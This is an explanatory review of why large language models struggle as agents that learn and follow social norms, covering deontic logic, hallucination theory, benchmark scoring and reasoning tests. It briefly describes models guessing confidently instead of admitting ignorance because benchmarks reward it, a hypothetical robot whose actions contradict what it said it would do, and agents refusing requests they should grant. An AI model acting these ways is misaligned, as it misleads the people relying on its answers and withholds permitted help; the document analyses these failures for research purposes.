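# Obstacles to using large language models as agents that know and follow social norms

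## What a norm-competent agent has to do, and why language models may fall short

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about what people may, must or must not do in a situation, and other people's reactions uphold it. It need not be written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the rules about how close to stand to someone while talking to them as one example. A reaction that penalises a breach is called a sanction, and it can range from a frown or a silence to exclusion from the group.

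A machine that learns norms by watching people has to distinguish them from other common behaviour. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it. Queueing to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in the coffee is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it. An observer who only counts what people do cannot tell the two apart, because the difference shows when somebody does otherwise. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever has to punish a breach, which would also make the norm hard for a newcomer to detect.

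An agent also cannot infer norms from its physical surroundings alone. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of the rule against riding a train without a ticket. A gate that opens only for valid tickets makes this rule impossible to break, but most norms cannot be enforced this way, and no gate can make someone do what an obligation requires. A robot therefore cannot tell whether it is allowed to open a drawer just from being able to open it.

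A norm-competent agent is a software agent or robot that can find out which norms hold where it acts, work out what they require and act accordingly. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) compares a robot in this position to a new employee on the first day in a care home. Nobody gives the employee a list of where to walk without disturbing the residents, when it is acceptable to change the television channel, or how residents line up for snacks. People learn these things fairly quickly, mostly by watching others and noticing corrections, and a care robot in the same common room would have to learn them the same way.

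### Norms written by hand

Researchers studied norms in multi-agent systems, which are groups of autonomous programs that interact, long before language models. They usually used deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that agent A must pay a fee if it enters a park. An engineer writes such rules in advance, each agent's reasoning engine processes them, and a monitoring program or the other agents can fine or exclude any agent that breaks one. The designer can prove that certain bad states, such as gridlock, never occur as long as the agents follow the rules.

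A rule for a care robot, worked out by Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, gives a better idea of the labour involved. In English, the robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Each piece of information gets a letter: *a* for "the user asks", *d* for "the user is dressed", *h* for "the user is highly distressed", *o* for an obligation to open the curtains, *n* for an obligation not to open them, and *s* for an obligation to tell the user why. The rule then comes to three conditionals:

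- *a* ∧ *d* → *o* (asked, and the user is dressed: open)
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s* (asked, undressed, not distressed: keep them closed and explain)
- *a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o* (asked, undressed, distressed: open)

This is ordinary propositional logic, with obligations represented by single letters, and Troquard and colleagues argue that rules of this form need no stronger logic. When the sensors detect *a* and *d*, a theorem prover derives *o*, and anyone can check that step.

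If the user is dressed but a second resident is asleep in the room, the formula still yields *o*. Someone has to foresee this case and add another "unless", and do the same for every other case that a sensible carer would handle without thinking. The formula also takes *d* and *h* as given, although recognising distress may well be the harder part of the job.

The number of such rules grows quickly. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms named belonged to only one scene. The researchers warn that checking every candidate action against all these norms could lead to a computational explosion. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) builds up a body of norms case by case, on the model of precedent in the common law. One possible application is a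 robot childminder. This approach removes the need to write every norm in advance, but somebody still has to decide the cases.

Even a complete rulebook goes out of date in an open system, where agents come and go and norms change. This is the main complaint of multi-agent researchers Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield (2024) in *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs*. They propose that a large language model supply the knowledge that engineers used to write by hand.

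### What a language model adds

A large language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to compute which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. The program builds an answer by picking a likely token, appending it and repeating the calculation. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. People write a great deal about rudeness, duty and embarrassment, so a model that predicts their writing well will often answer questions about manners well. The same procedure can also produce a hallucination, a fluent and plausible statement that is false or has no basis in any source.

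The prompt is the text that the model continues. A robot's software might use it to describe the scene and ask which norm applies. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so whatever the prompt adds is lost when the session ends. Bădică and colleagues give the example of a made-up change of chief executive at Google. A model will use the new name if the prompt contains it, but the next user will not benefit. Similarly, a household rule against shoes upstairs has to be in the prompt every time it matters. Many systems therefore rely on retrieval, which fetches passages from a store of documents and adds them to the prompt.

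Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which changes its weights. For norms, the data usually consist of short descriptions of situations, each with a human judgement attached. The changes last, but this is also a drawback. Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model holds a static set of norms, whereas a group's norms shift, and retraining the model after every shift is impractical.

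A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding other software, which Savarimuthu and colleagues, following an earlier survey, divide into four modules. The profile holds the agent's role, personality and relationships (for example, a childminder for a particular family). Memory records what has happened to the agent, planning breaks a large task into smaller ones, and the action module turns a decision into an action in the world. They propose that memory also store newly found norms, that the planning module determine which norm applies and what other people's reactions imply, and that the action module select an action that respects the norm.

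### Rosie and the scissors

Savarimuthu and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a scenario but report no trial of it. In it, a robot called Rosie looks after a child under three in the child's home. The child asks for large scissors because he wants to cut up paper and colour the pieces. Rosie knows some generic norms but not every form they take, and it can consult a language model trained on childcare situations.

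Rosie needs several abilities here, and they can fail separately. Norm discovery means finding out which norms exist in a society or a domain at all, and it has to supply the generic norms with which Rosie starts. Norm identification means deciding which known norm applies to this request. Normative reasoning takes the norm and the facts and infers what is required, permitted, forbidden or violated. Norm conformance is choosing and carrying out an action that respects the norm. (Savarimuthu and colleagues treat identification as a part of reasoning. Keeping them apart helps with diagnosis, since an agent may reason faultlessly from a norm that has no bearing on the case.)

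Rosie first asks the model whether fetching the scissors would violate any norm, and learns that it would violate two. The answer depends heavily on how the scene is described in text. If the description leaves out the child's age, a request for scissors and paper looks like an ordinary craft lesson. The model might also miss a rule specific to this family, report a norm that nobody holds, or give a different answer if the software phrased the question differently.

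The same research group provides some evidence on how well models handle scenes that aren't already described in text. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) asked five models eight questions about each of thirty short stories, such as what the norm was and whether anyone had broken it. They then asked the same questions about comic strips of the stories. The models averaged about 95% on the text and 84% on the pictures. All five date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may read pictures better, but a robot in a kitchen gets its information from cameras and can't count on having a written summary.

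Next, Rosie asks the model to explain the violation. The reason matters because it determines what the norm covers. If the reason is that children should not have scissors, the norm rules out every pair in the house, but if it is that a child under three should not have large, sharp scissors, a small, blunt pair may be acceptable. The model generates its reason in the same way as the rest of its text, so even a convincing explanation may be wrong or have had nothing to do with the verdict.

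Rosie then asks for an alternative that breaks no norm and still gives the child what he wants. The model suggests safety scissors, with the mother's consent. Because the same model proposes the action and judges whether it is acceptable, it may well overlook a norm that it overlooked at the start. The request also creates a conflict between norms, since a childminder ought to help the child as well as protect him. Malle and colleagues propose that an agent settle such conflicts by how strongly the community demands each norm, on a scale where "frowned upon" is much weaker than "forbidden". A model that misjudges these strengths will either refuse requests it should grant or grant requests it should refuse, and only the second mistake looks like a safety failure.

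The fourth step is to reply to the child. Rosie's planning module then has to carry out what Rosie said it would do, in this order: ask the mother, fetch the safety scissors, and give them to the child. If a robot promises to ask the mother but goes straight to the drawer, it has broken the norm even though it reasoned correctly, and it would still pass a test that examines only its words.

Afterwards Rosie stores the specific norms in memory so it can apply them next time without consulting the model. Savarimuthu and colleagues compare this to how people greet each other without thinking but stop to think in unfamiliar situations. Storing the norms saves time and money, but it also means that Rosie will keep applying any mistake made in the earlier steps. Correct norms can also become outdated, since a rule that is right for a child under three will be wrong when the child is a few years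 older.

In this story, Rosie learns only from its own model. Norm acquisition, by contrast, means learning an unfamiliar norm from other agents' behaviour and sanctions. Suppose the mother frowns when the child cuts paper over the carpet. Rosie would have to notice the frown, connect it with the carpet rather than with the scissors or the noise, and behave differently the next day. Savarimuthu and colleagues want their agent to learn from being told off, and assign this task to the planning module, but the scissors scenario does not involve such learning. Malle and colleagues consider acquisition the greatest challenge in the design. Several recent works use the term "normative competence" only for abilities of this kind. *Reading the Room* (2026), for example, uses it to mean discerning and following a group's implicit order so as to avoid exclusion.

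### Five challenges and a forecast

Savarimuthu and colleagues listed five obstacles. The one closest to their own field is architecture, because software has to translate what an agent perceives into prompts, and the model's sentences back into actions that the agent can execute. Another is the limits of the models themselves. They hallucinate, and on the evidence of the time they reasoned far less well than people. Getting a proper answer from them also took a carefully written prompt, which required human expertise. The third obstacle is resources. Training a model from scratch was beyond an average researcher, fine-tuning needed a well-equipped machine, and even prompting a commercial model took appreciable time and money. The fourth is data. Experts who can annotate the norms of a trade are expensive, material on particular cultures is even harder to obtain, and models perform much worse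 in languages with little digital text. The last is ethics, which includes privacy, transparency, reproducibility, explainability and bias, as well as some researchers' objection to using AI systems for moral reasoning at all.

They nevertheless expected most of the challenges that stem from the models to be largely resolved "in the near future", and invited multi-agent researchers to proceed with the architecture. They based this 2024 forecast on the speed of the field, on retrieval as a remedy for hallucination, and on low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs much less memory.

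Both techniques are useful, but neither covers every item on the list. Retrieval can fetch only written norms, and the norms of a care home's common room are mostly unwritten. Low-rank adaptation reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, but it doesn't address the shortage of annotated examples from a given trade or culture.

In the 2026 story test by Chowdhury and colleagues, the 95% accuracy on text seems to support the forecast, but models did worse on metanorms, which are norms about enforcing norms, such as scolding bystanders who let a breach pass. Median accuracy over text and pictures together was 75% for metanorms, against about 96% for plain violations. The five norms in the stories were also very familiar: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual, and giving up a seat to the elderly. Li and colleagues object that the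 norms in this general type of test may already appear in a model's training data. If so, a high score shows that the model can recall and apply a well-known norm, but not whether it could learn one that holds only in the building where it works.

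## What the model knows about norms and when it invents them

Language models know the norms that most people in a large, well-documented society share. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 pairs, made by combining 37 behaviours, such as singing, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a job interview and a church. The researchers recruited 555 people in the United States in January 2023, and each person rated 50 pairs on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models had to predict the average rating of each pair.

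The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, to estimate the average American rating of each pair to two decimals. They asked five times and averaged the answers. The estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. All 555 raters were further off. The raters could give only whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to match, the model still beat 553 of the raters. In August 2025 they repeated the test with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which beat 98% to 99.5% of the raters, or 96% to 98.7% after rounding.

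The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had to predict the average rating while the people gave their own opinions. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counts as inaccurate, even if they know that most people disapprove. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be. That is plausible up to a point, but the raters might have done much better if they had been asked to guess the average. The R² does not depend on this comparison, so it is the more reliable result for someone building an agent.

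A model can fit the ratings well overall and still miss some by a wide margin. GPT-4.5 gave reading in church 2.73 (raters: 6.43), waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02 (raters: 7.72) and running at a football game 7.77 (raters: 4.55). Strimling and colleagues suspect that people who hear "reading in church" think of hymn books and scripture, while the models' estimates fit someone reading a novel. Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class at about 2, almost six points below the raters, so an agent that acted on this estimate would object to a student reading a textbook in class.

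The models also tended to err in the same direction, with some exceptions (GPT-5 overrated reading in church). Across the 555 pairs, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. A second model is therefore a weaker check for builders than it seems, since two models may agree because they share a mistake.

### From generating text to classifying it

The errors described so far are misjudgements about norms that people often write about. Models also state falsehoods about things they have little or no information on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

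To explain this, they start with pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. They assume every training text is true, which rules out bad data as the cause. They then divide all plausible texts into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. "I don't know" counts as valid.

Next they set up a task of sorting valid texts from errors. Half of the items are valid texts, in the same proportions as in the training data, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task by accepting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejecting it otherwise.

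Mistakes in sorting imply mistakes in writing. Suppose the classifier accepts a false text. The model must have given that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will generate the text at least that often. In the sorting task the same text has a weight of only 1/(2|*E*|), which is where a factor of two comes from. Now suppose the classifier rejects a true text. The model has then given the truth too little probability, and the missing probability has to go to other texts. If the model's probabilities match the real frequencies overall, most of it goes to errors. The result is an inequality:

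err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of items that the classifier sorts wrongly. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and their true total probability. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |*V*|/|*E*| is only about 0.005. If the classifier sorts 10% of such statements wrongly and δ is small, close to 20% or more of what the model writes about birthdays will be false.

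The classifier fails more often when there is no pattern to learn. Spelling follows patterns, but a person's birthday can't be predicted from their name. Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts without a pattern, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

The reasoning goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species that she saw only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species she has not yet seen. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, many other birthdays probably do not appear at all, and the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once are a measure of what is missing, and the model may well remember those particular facts correctly. The full formula, which holds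 with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the share of facts that appear once, min|*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. The third term matters when data are scarce. With a million examples it comes to about 0.12, which would cancel more than half of a 20% rate, but with a hundred million it is under 0.015.

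*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, journal version) lists politeness, along with grammar and spelling, as a pattern that models can learn. It gives town meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear only once.

### Grading that rewards guessing

These bounds apply to a calibrated model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce hallucination, and the bounds don't rule out success. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it looks up answers in a fixed database and prints "I don't know" when it finds none.

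Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that hallucination is inevitable for every model. They number all possible models and inputs, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. This proves that errors exist, but not how common they are, and a truth built to contradict each model need not resemble anything a care robot has to know. The proof also counts any output that differs from the truth as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the research by Kalai's group, that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain, though it grants that accuracy will never reach 100%. Much of the disagreement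 is therefore about whether abstaining counts as failing, which it need not for a robot that can ask the child's mother.

The question is then why models guess so often when they could abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests on which developers compare and tune them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that an answer ought to reach. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 at this place, but its own formula gives 3, as does the journal version.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of

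0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so the model should abstain. At 80% the expected score is +0.2, and it should answer.

If the test only marks answers right or wrong, the 60% guess has an expected score of +0.6 and abstaining scores 0. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

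### Applying the argument to norms

Kalai and colleagues write about facts in general, so applying their argument to local norms is an inference. It seems reasonable, because a claim about what a group expects can be false just as a claim about a birthday can. For example, "Residents here keep the same chair every day" is true of some care homes and false of others. People often write about queueing, but a care home's rule about chairs may appear only once, in the minutes of a residents' meeting, or more likely nowhere. A model asked about that rule can draw only on what is usual in care homes, and its training has favoured giving a plausible answer over admitting ignorance.

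The theory helps to predict where models will make up norms, but it does not fit norms exactly and cannot give a rate. The formula for facts that appear once assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to one another. Local norms resemble norms elsewhere, so a guess about seating should be right more often than a guess about a birthday. The general inequality also gives a weak bound when there are few wrong answers. If the question is whether visitors may use the staff kitchen, there is only one wrong answer, and |*V*|/|*E*| is large enough to cancel the rest of the right-hand side. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for such cases. With two options and no chance to abstain, the error rate is at least the lowest sorting error that any classifier built from that type of model can reach. Members of a group may also disagree about a norm, in which case there is no single right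 answer.

A false claim about a norm can arise in several ways, and a builder needs to know which, because each calls for a different check. An *invented* norm is one that nobody holds. For example, a robot might announce that residents must sign for the television remote, when no care home has any such rule. A *misplaced* norm is a real one in the wrong group. If the care home down the road does make residents sign for the remote, the robot's claim is no less false in this one, but a search will turn up a document that appears to confirm it. Groups whose norms are poorly documented are probably the most exposed to this error, since better-documented groups will fill the gap. With a *misread* norm, the right source is available and the model gets its content wrong. (An agent can also infer a spurious rule from watching people, but that error does not start from text.)

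### Misreading a norm that is in the prompt

Contracts state norms explicitly, which makes them a good place to look for misreadings. Haque and Singh (2024), in *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 150 clauses from a collection annotated by legal experts. They picked 100 at random from clauses on termination, change of control and similar matters, and chose another 50 for difficult wording, such as "unless" or several uses of "and" and "or". The model had to identify who was bound, towards whom, under what condition (the antecedent) and to what result (the consequent). It also had to classify each norm as a commitment, a prohibition, an authorisation or a power. An authorisation permits an action, such as a manufacturer's use of the buyer's equipment. Using a power also changes the norms themselves, as when a buyer cancels an order.

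The model did well on many clauses, but on others it confused what a party *may* do with what it *must* do. From a clause saying that a party may terminate an agreement after a change of control, it extracted both a permission and a commitment to terminate. A care robot that made this mistake with the rule "visitors may take residents into the garden" would start telling visitors that they must take residents outside.

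The model also left out details that mattered. One agreement ran until 18 March 2021 unless either side ended it earlier with 30 days' written notice, and none of the three norms the model extracted contained the date or the 30 days. In another case, two conditions joined by "and" had to hold before a company could transfer a contract, and the model turned one into the result of the other.

In the clearest hallucination, the model expanded "VS" to "Vendor Services" in a clause where it stood for the company VirtualScopics. The same output contains what looks like a worse error, which Haque and Singh do not discuss. The clause forbade VS to refer work to other providers *unless* a partner firm declined it. The extracted norm makes the partner's refusal the condition for the ban, so it forbids the referral exactly when the contract allows it.

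Haque and Singh did not measure error rates, and GPT-3.5-Turbo is several generations old, so their work cannot show how often current models make such errors. The output is also hard to check. Their example of a correct extraction classifies a right to terminate as an authorisation, although by their own definitions termination is usually a power. The study does show that a model can get a norm wrong even when its prompt contains the norm's full text.

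### Retrieval from a store of written norms

The obvious remedy for invented norms is to have the model retrieve text from house rules, staff manuals and similar documents. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search or retrieval reduced hallucination. They add that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive. This will happen often with unwritten norms. Mohsin and colleagues describe further weaknesses of retrieval: the prompt has limited room, the system may rank the wrong passage highest, and the answer may only loosely reflect the retrieved text.

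Retrieval can make misplaced norms worse, because a rule from the wrong care home looks like evidence. To guard against this, each stored norm would have to be labeled with whose it is and where and when it holds, and the software would have to filter on these labels before passing anything to the model. Misreadings need a separate check of the answer against the retrieved passage, because retrieving the right text did not prevent them in the contract study.

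### Tying rules to what exists in the setting

A stricter approach allows a generated rule to refer only to things that exist where the rule will apply. Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this on workplace rules in *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*. The system receives a goal, such as regulating attendance in a restaurant, along with the restaurant's roles, places, objects, actions and records, and must write an enforceable rule. A model simply given these instructions may write a fluent rule that depends on staff testimony or a tracking system when the restaurant has only check-in records.

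Their method divides a rule into five parts: whom it covers (scope), what sets it off (trigger), what it demands (norm), what counts as proof (evidence) and how to handle a breach (procedure). For each part, the software gathers candidates from templates, from the description of the setting, from the records and from a language model, and discards those that refer to things the setting lacks. It then searches for a good combination. At each of 200 steps it proposes a change and compares the new score *s′* with the old score *s*, accepting the change with probability

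min(1, exp((*s′* − *s*)/0.08))

The search always accepts a change that improves the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score by 0.08 about 37% of the time, which keeps it from settling too early on a mediocre rule. A model puts the rule into ordinary prose only after the search has ended.

Kong and colleagues tested this method on 88 goals, three times each. The average quality of the rules, as judged by another model (GPT-5.1), rose from 68.8% with direct prompting to 81.0% with the full method. They also checked automatically whether each rule was feasible in its setting. The pass rate was 0% for both direct prompting and a retrieval-style method that put grounding material into the prompt, compared with 51.1% for the full method. Leaving out the candidates proposed by the language model raised the pass rate to 77.3% but lowered quality to 67.2%.

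The zeros call for some caution because Kong and colleagues designed the check themselves, and it examines the five-part structure, which their method builds and direct prompting does not. A version of the method without grounding in the records passed 74.6% of the time, more than the full version, so the check must measure something besides grounding. On 53 tasks based on real policies, where the input listed the trigger and the required evidence, direct prompting passed 62.3% of the time and the full method passed 100%. In an audit of 48 tasks, human annotators judged 75% of the full method's rules to be executable. The method also needs an accurate description of the setting, and quality dropped by 9.7 points when the researchers supplied a wrong one.

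A more basic limit for a norm-competent agent is that the method generates new rules and does not identify the ones people already hold. A rule can mention only real rooms, people and records and still be one that nobody in the building follows or expects others to follow. The method could still be useful as a filter. A care robot could at least use it to discard any supposed norm about a sign-out sheet that does not exist.

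### Abstaining and asking

The remaining remedy is for the agent to say that it does not know, or to ask someone who does. In the journal version of their work, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple form of this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it returns the first; otherwise it abstains. In the table below, the shares of wrong answers come from subtracting one published score from another. The rest of each model's responses are abstentions.

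| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with the extra step | Wrong, with the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Three of the models gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a third fewer. All four also gave fewer correct answers, by 3 to 13 percentage points. Each would drop on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, which gives developers a reason not to add the step. The builder of a care robot, who isn't competing on a leaderboard, may gladly accept the loss.

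The same scoring rule could help the builder decide when the robot should ask. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the robot should act on its own judgement only when its confidence exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). For handing scissors to a toddler, *L* might be 9, giving a threshold of 90%, while for changing the television channel it might be 1, giving 50%. This works only if the model's confidence is trustworthy, and the results on that are discouraging. Kalai and colleagues told the models in the prompt how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more when the stakes were higher, but at settings equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra step, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

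The website Live in the Future gives hallucination rates for 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are most likely shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. They cannot be shares of all questions, because the site also reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly. If so, GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to about 37% of all questions and abstained on only about 6%. The figures are second-hand, and neither this test nor SimpleQA measures knowledge of norms, so they are better evidence of how readily current models guess than of how often the models would invent a rule for a care home.

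Checking a model's answers against each other catches answers that change from one attempt to the next, as the three birthdays did, but not a misjudgement that the model repeats. This is a particular weakness with norms. GPT-4.5's low rating for reading in church was already an average over five attempts, so a consistency check might well have missed the error. Comparing it with Claude Sonnet 4's rating would not have helped, since that was even lower.

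## Reasoning from a norm to a verdict

An agent that knows the right norm still has to work out what the norm requires. Suppose a robot knows that staff in its care home must knock before entering a resident's room. It has to infer from this rule and the facts whether it may open a particular door now, and whether the nurse who just walked in broke the rule. Researchers can test this step separately by putting the norm in the prompt, so that a wrong answer can't come from not knowing it.

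### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic writes O*A* for "it is obligatory to do *A*" and P*A* for "it is permitted to do *A*". With ¬ for "not", the three basic kinds of norm look like this:

- Obligation, O*A*: visitors must sign the guest book.
- Permission, P*A*: visitors may bring flowers.
- Prohibition, O¬*A*: visitors must not smoke in the bedrooms.

A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, which is the same as a lack of permission to do it, so O¬*A* is equivalent to ¬P*A*. Similarly, ¬O*A* is equivalent to P¬*A*. For example, if visitors don't have to bring flowers, they may come without any.

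Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, adds that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. This assumes that norms never require and forbid the same action. Social norms sometimes do. For example, if a child asks the robot Rosie for scissors, Rosie ought both to give him what he asks for and to keep scissors away from him. But if only one norm applies, there is no conflict, and it should be safe to infer that an obligatory action is permitted.

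Here, "permitted" means only that no norm forbids the action, whereas in ordinary speech "you may leave" usually suggests that you may also stay. Several of the apparent mistakes below depend on this difference.

### Accepting an inference but rejecting its equivalent

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 640 problems that each consist of one premise and one hypothesis. The model has to answer whether the hypothesis follows. The problems cover eleven patterns of inference, including these two:

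- It is obligatory to answer your question, so it is permitted to answer it. (O*A* ⇒ P*A*)
- It is not permitted to answer your question, so it is not obligatory to answer it. (¬P*A* ⇒ ¬O*A*)

The two inferences are logically equivalent. Each fails only if an action is obligatory but not permitted, so anyone who accepts one has to accept the other. Ozeki and colleagues tested five models, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), accepted the second inference in all 60 problems of that type but the first in only 34 of 60 (57%).

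GPT-4o was also unreliable at inferring that what is not permitted must not be done. It got only 72% of such problems right, such as inferring "you must not litter" from "you are not permitted to litter." In a robot, this error could matter more than failing to infer that an obligatory act is permitted, which would probably just lead the robot to ask. A robot told that it is not permitted to open the medicine cabinet may open it anyway if it fails to infer that it must leave the cabinet shut.

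Some of the errors look more like disagreements about English. Ozeki and colleagues use five phrases for permission, including "you can choose to". When asked to explain its answer, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "you must take care of your health" to "you can choose to take care of your health" on the grounds that a choice implies the freedom not to. That is a reasonable reading. If "can choose to" means that both doing and not doing the thing are permitted, it contradicts the obligation, and the model was right to reject the inference.

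The number of errors this explains is uncertain. If the five phrases occur equally often, about 12 of the 60 problems contain "can choose to". When the prompt included solved examples, GPT-4o missed 11 of the 60, and both of the errors that Ozeki and colleagues print for this pattern contain the phrase. Most of those 11 errors may therefore come from disagreement over what the phrase means. Without examples, GPT-4o missed 26, too many for this phrase alone to explain.

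### What the overall scores hide

On all 640 problems, GPT-4o scored 84% with no examples, 97% with examples, and 85% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. These totals include 160 problems that contain the word "or", for which the answer key departs from standard deontic logic.

Standard logic lets you infer "*A* or *B*" from *A*, so it also lets you infer "you must post the letter or burn it" from "you must post the letter", which sounds absurd and is known as Ross's paradox. Conversely, most people who hear "you may have tea or coffee" conclude that they may have coffee, but standard deontic logic doesn't allow that inference. The answer key matches ordinary intuition in both cases. This is a sensible choice for an agent that has to deal with people, but a program that followed standard deontic logic perfectly would get all 160 of these questions wrong and score 75%.

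Without the "or" problems, GPT-4o's published results come to about 91% accuracy with no examples, 96% with examples and 85% with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning therefore lowered accuracy on the uncontroversial problems, although the overall score rose slightly. Accuracy fell most, from 72% to 32%, on the prohibition pattern, which involves inferring "obligatory not to" from "not permitted". Ozeki and colleagues attribute such losses to mistakes in the intermediate steps that lead to a wrong conclusion.

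The score with examples is also less impressive than it seems. The prompt showed one solved problem for each of the eleven patterns, so the model could have matched each new problem to the example with the same pattern, a possibility Ozeki and colleagues raise. The builder of a care robot could easily put the same examples in the robot's prompt, and probably should, but they would help less with inferences whose pattern nobody had thought to include.

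The content of the statements also affected accuracy. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 94% when the statements fitted common sense, 87% when they contained made-up words, and 72% when they went against common sense (for instance, "it is not obligatory to care for your children"). Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because the problems that fit common sense don't include any that test Ross's paradox. Without the "or" problems, the gap shrinks from 22 percentage points to 10 (96% versus 86%).

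Even the smaller gap could cause problems for an agent meant to follow social norms, because local norms can be unusual. If a household asks guests to keep their shoes on, a model may have this rule in its prompt and still conclude that guests should take them off, as they should in most other homes.

Reaching a verdict usually takes more than one premise. In a second set of 480 problems, Ozeki and colleagues combined a general rule with a fact about a person. GPT-4o scored 78% without examples and had the most trouble when the fact contained a "not". For example, if all first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student, it doesn't follow that she is exempt, because another rule may require her to submit them. A robot that made this mistake with the rule "residents who have a cough must wear a mask" would tell everyone without a cough that they could take their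 masks off, even if another rule required them to wear masks during an outbreak.

### Models that reason before they answer

Nobody appears to have published results on these problems for reasoning models released in 2026, which are trained to write out their working at length before they answer. The 57% on "obligatory, so permitted" comes from a model more than two years old, so current models may not do as badly.

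The closest evidence comes from a related test by the same research group. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wason selection task, a classic puzzle from psychology. The solver gets a rule, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and four cards. Each card describes one case, with whether blood was spilled on one side and whether the nurse wore gloves on the other. The visible sides read "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The solver must pick the cards that need turning over to find out whether anyone broke the rule.

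The right answer is "blood" and "no gloves", because either card could belong to a nurse who is near spilled blood with bare hands. The "gloves" card is no use, because a nurse wearing gloves follows the rule whether or not there is blood. Fewer than 10% of people choose correctly when the rule is an arbitrary one about letters and numbers, but people do better when the rule is a norm.

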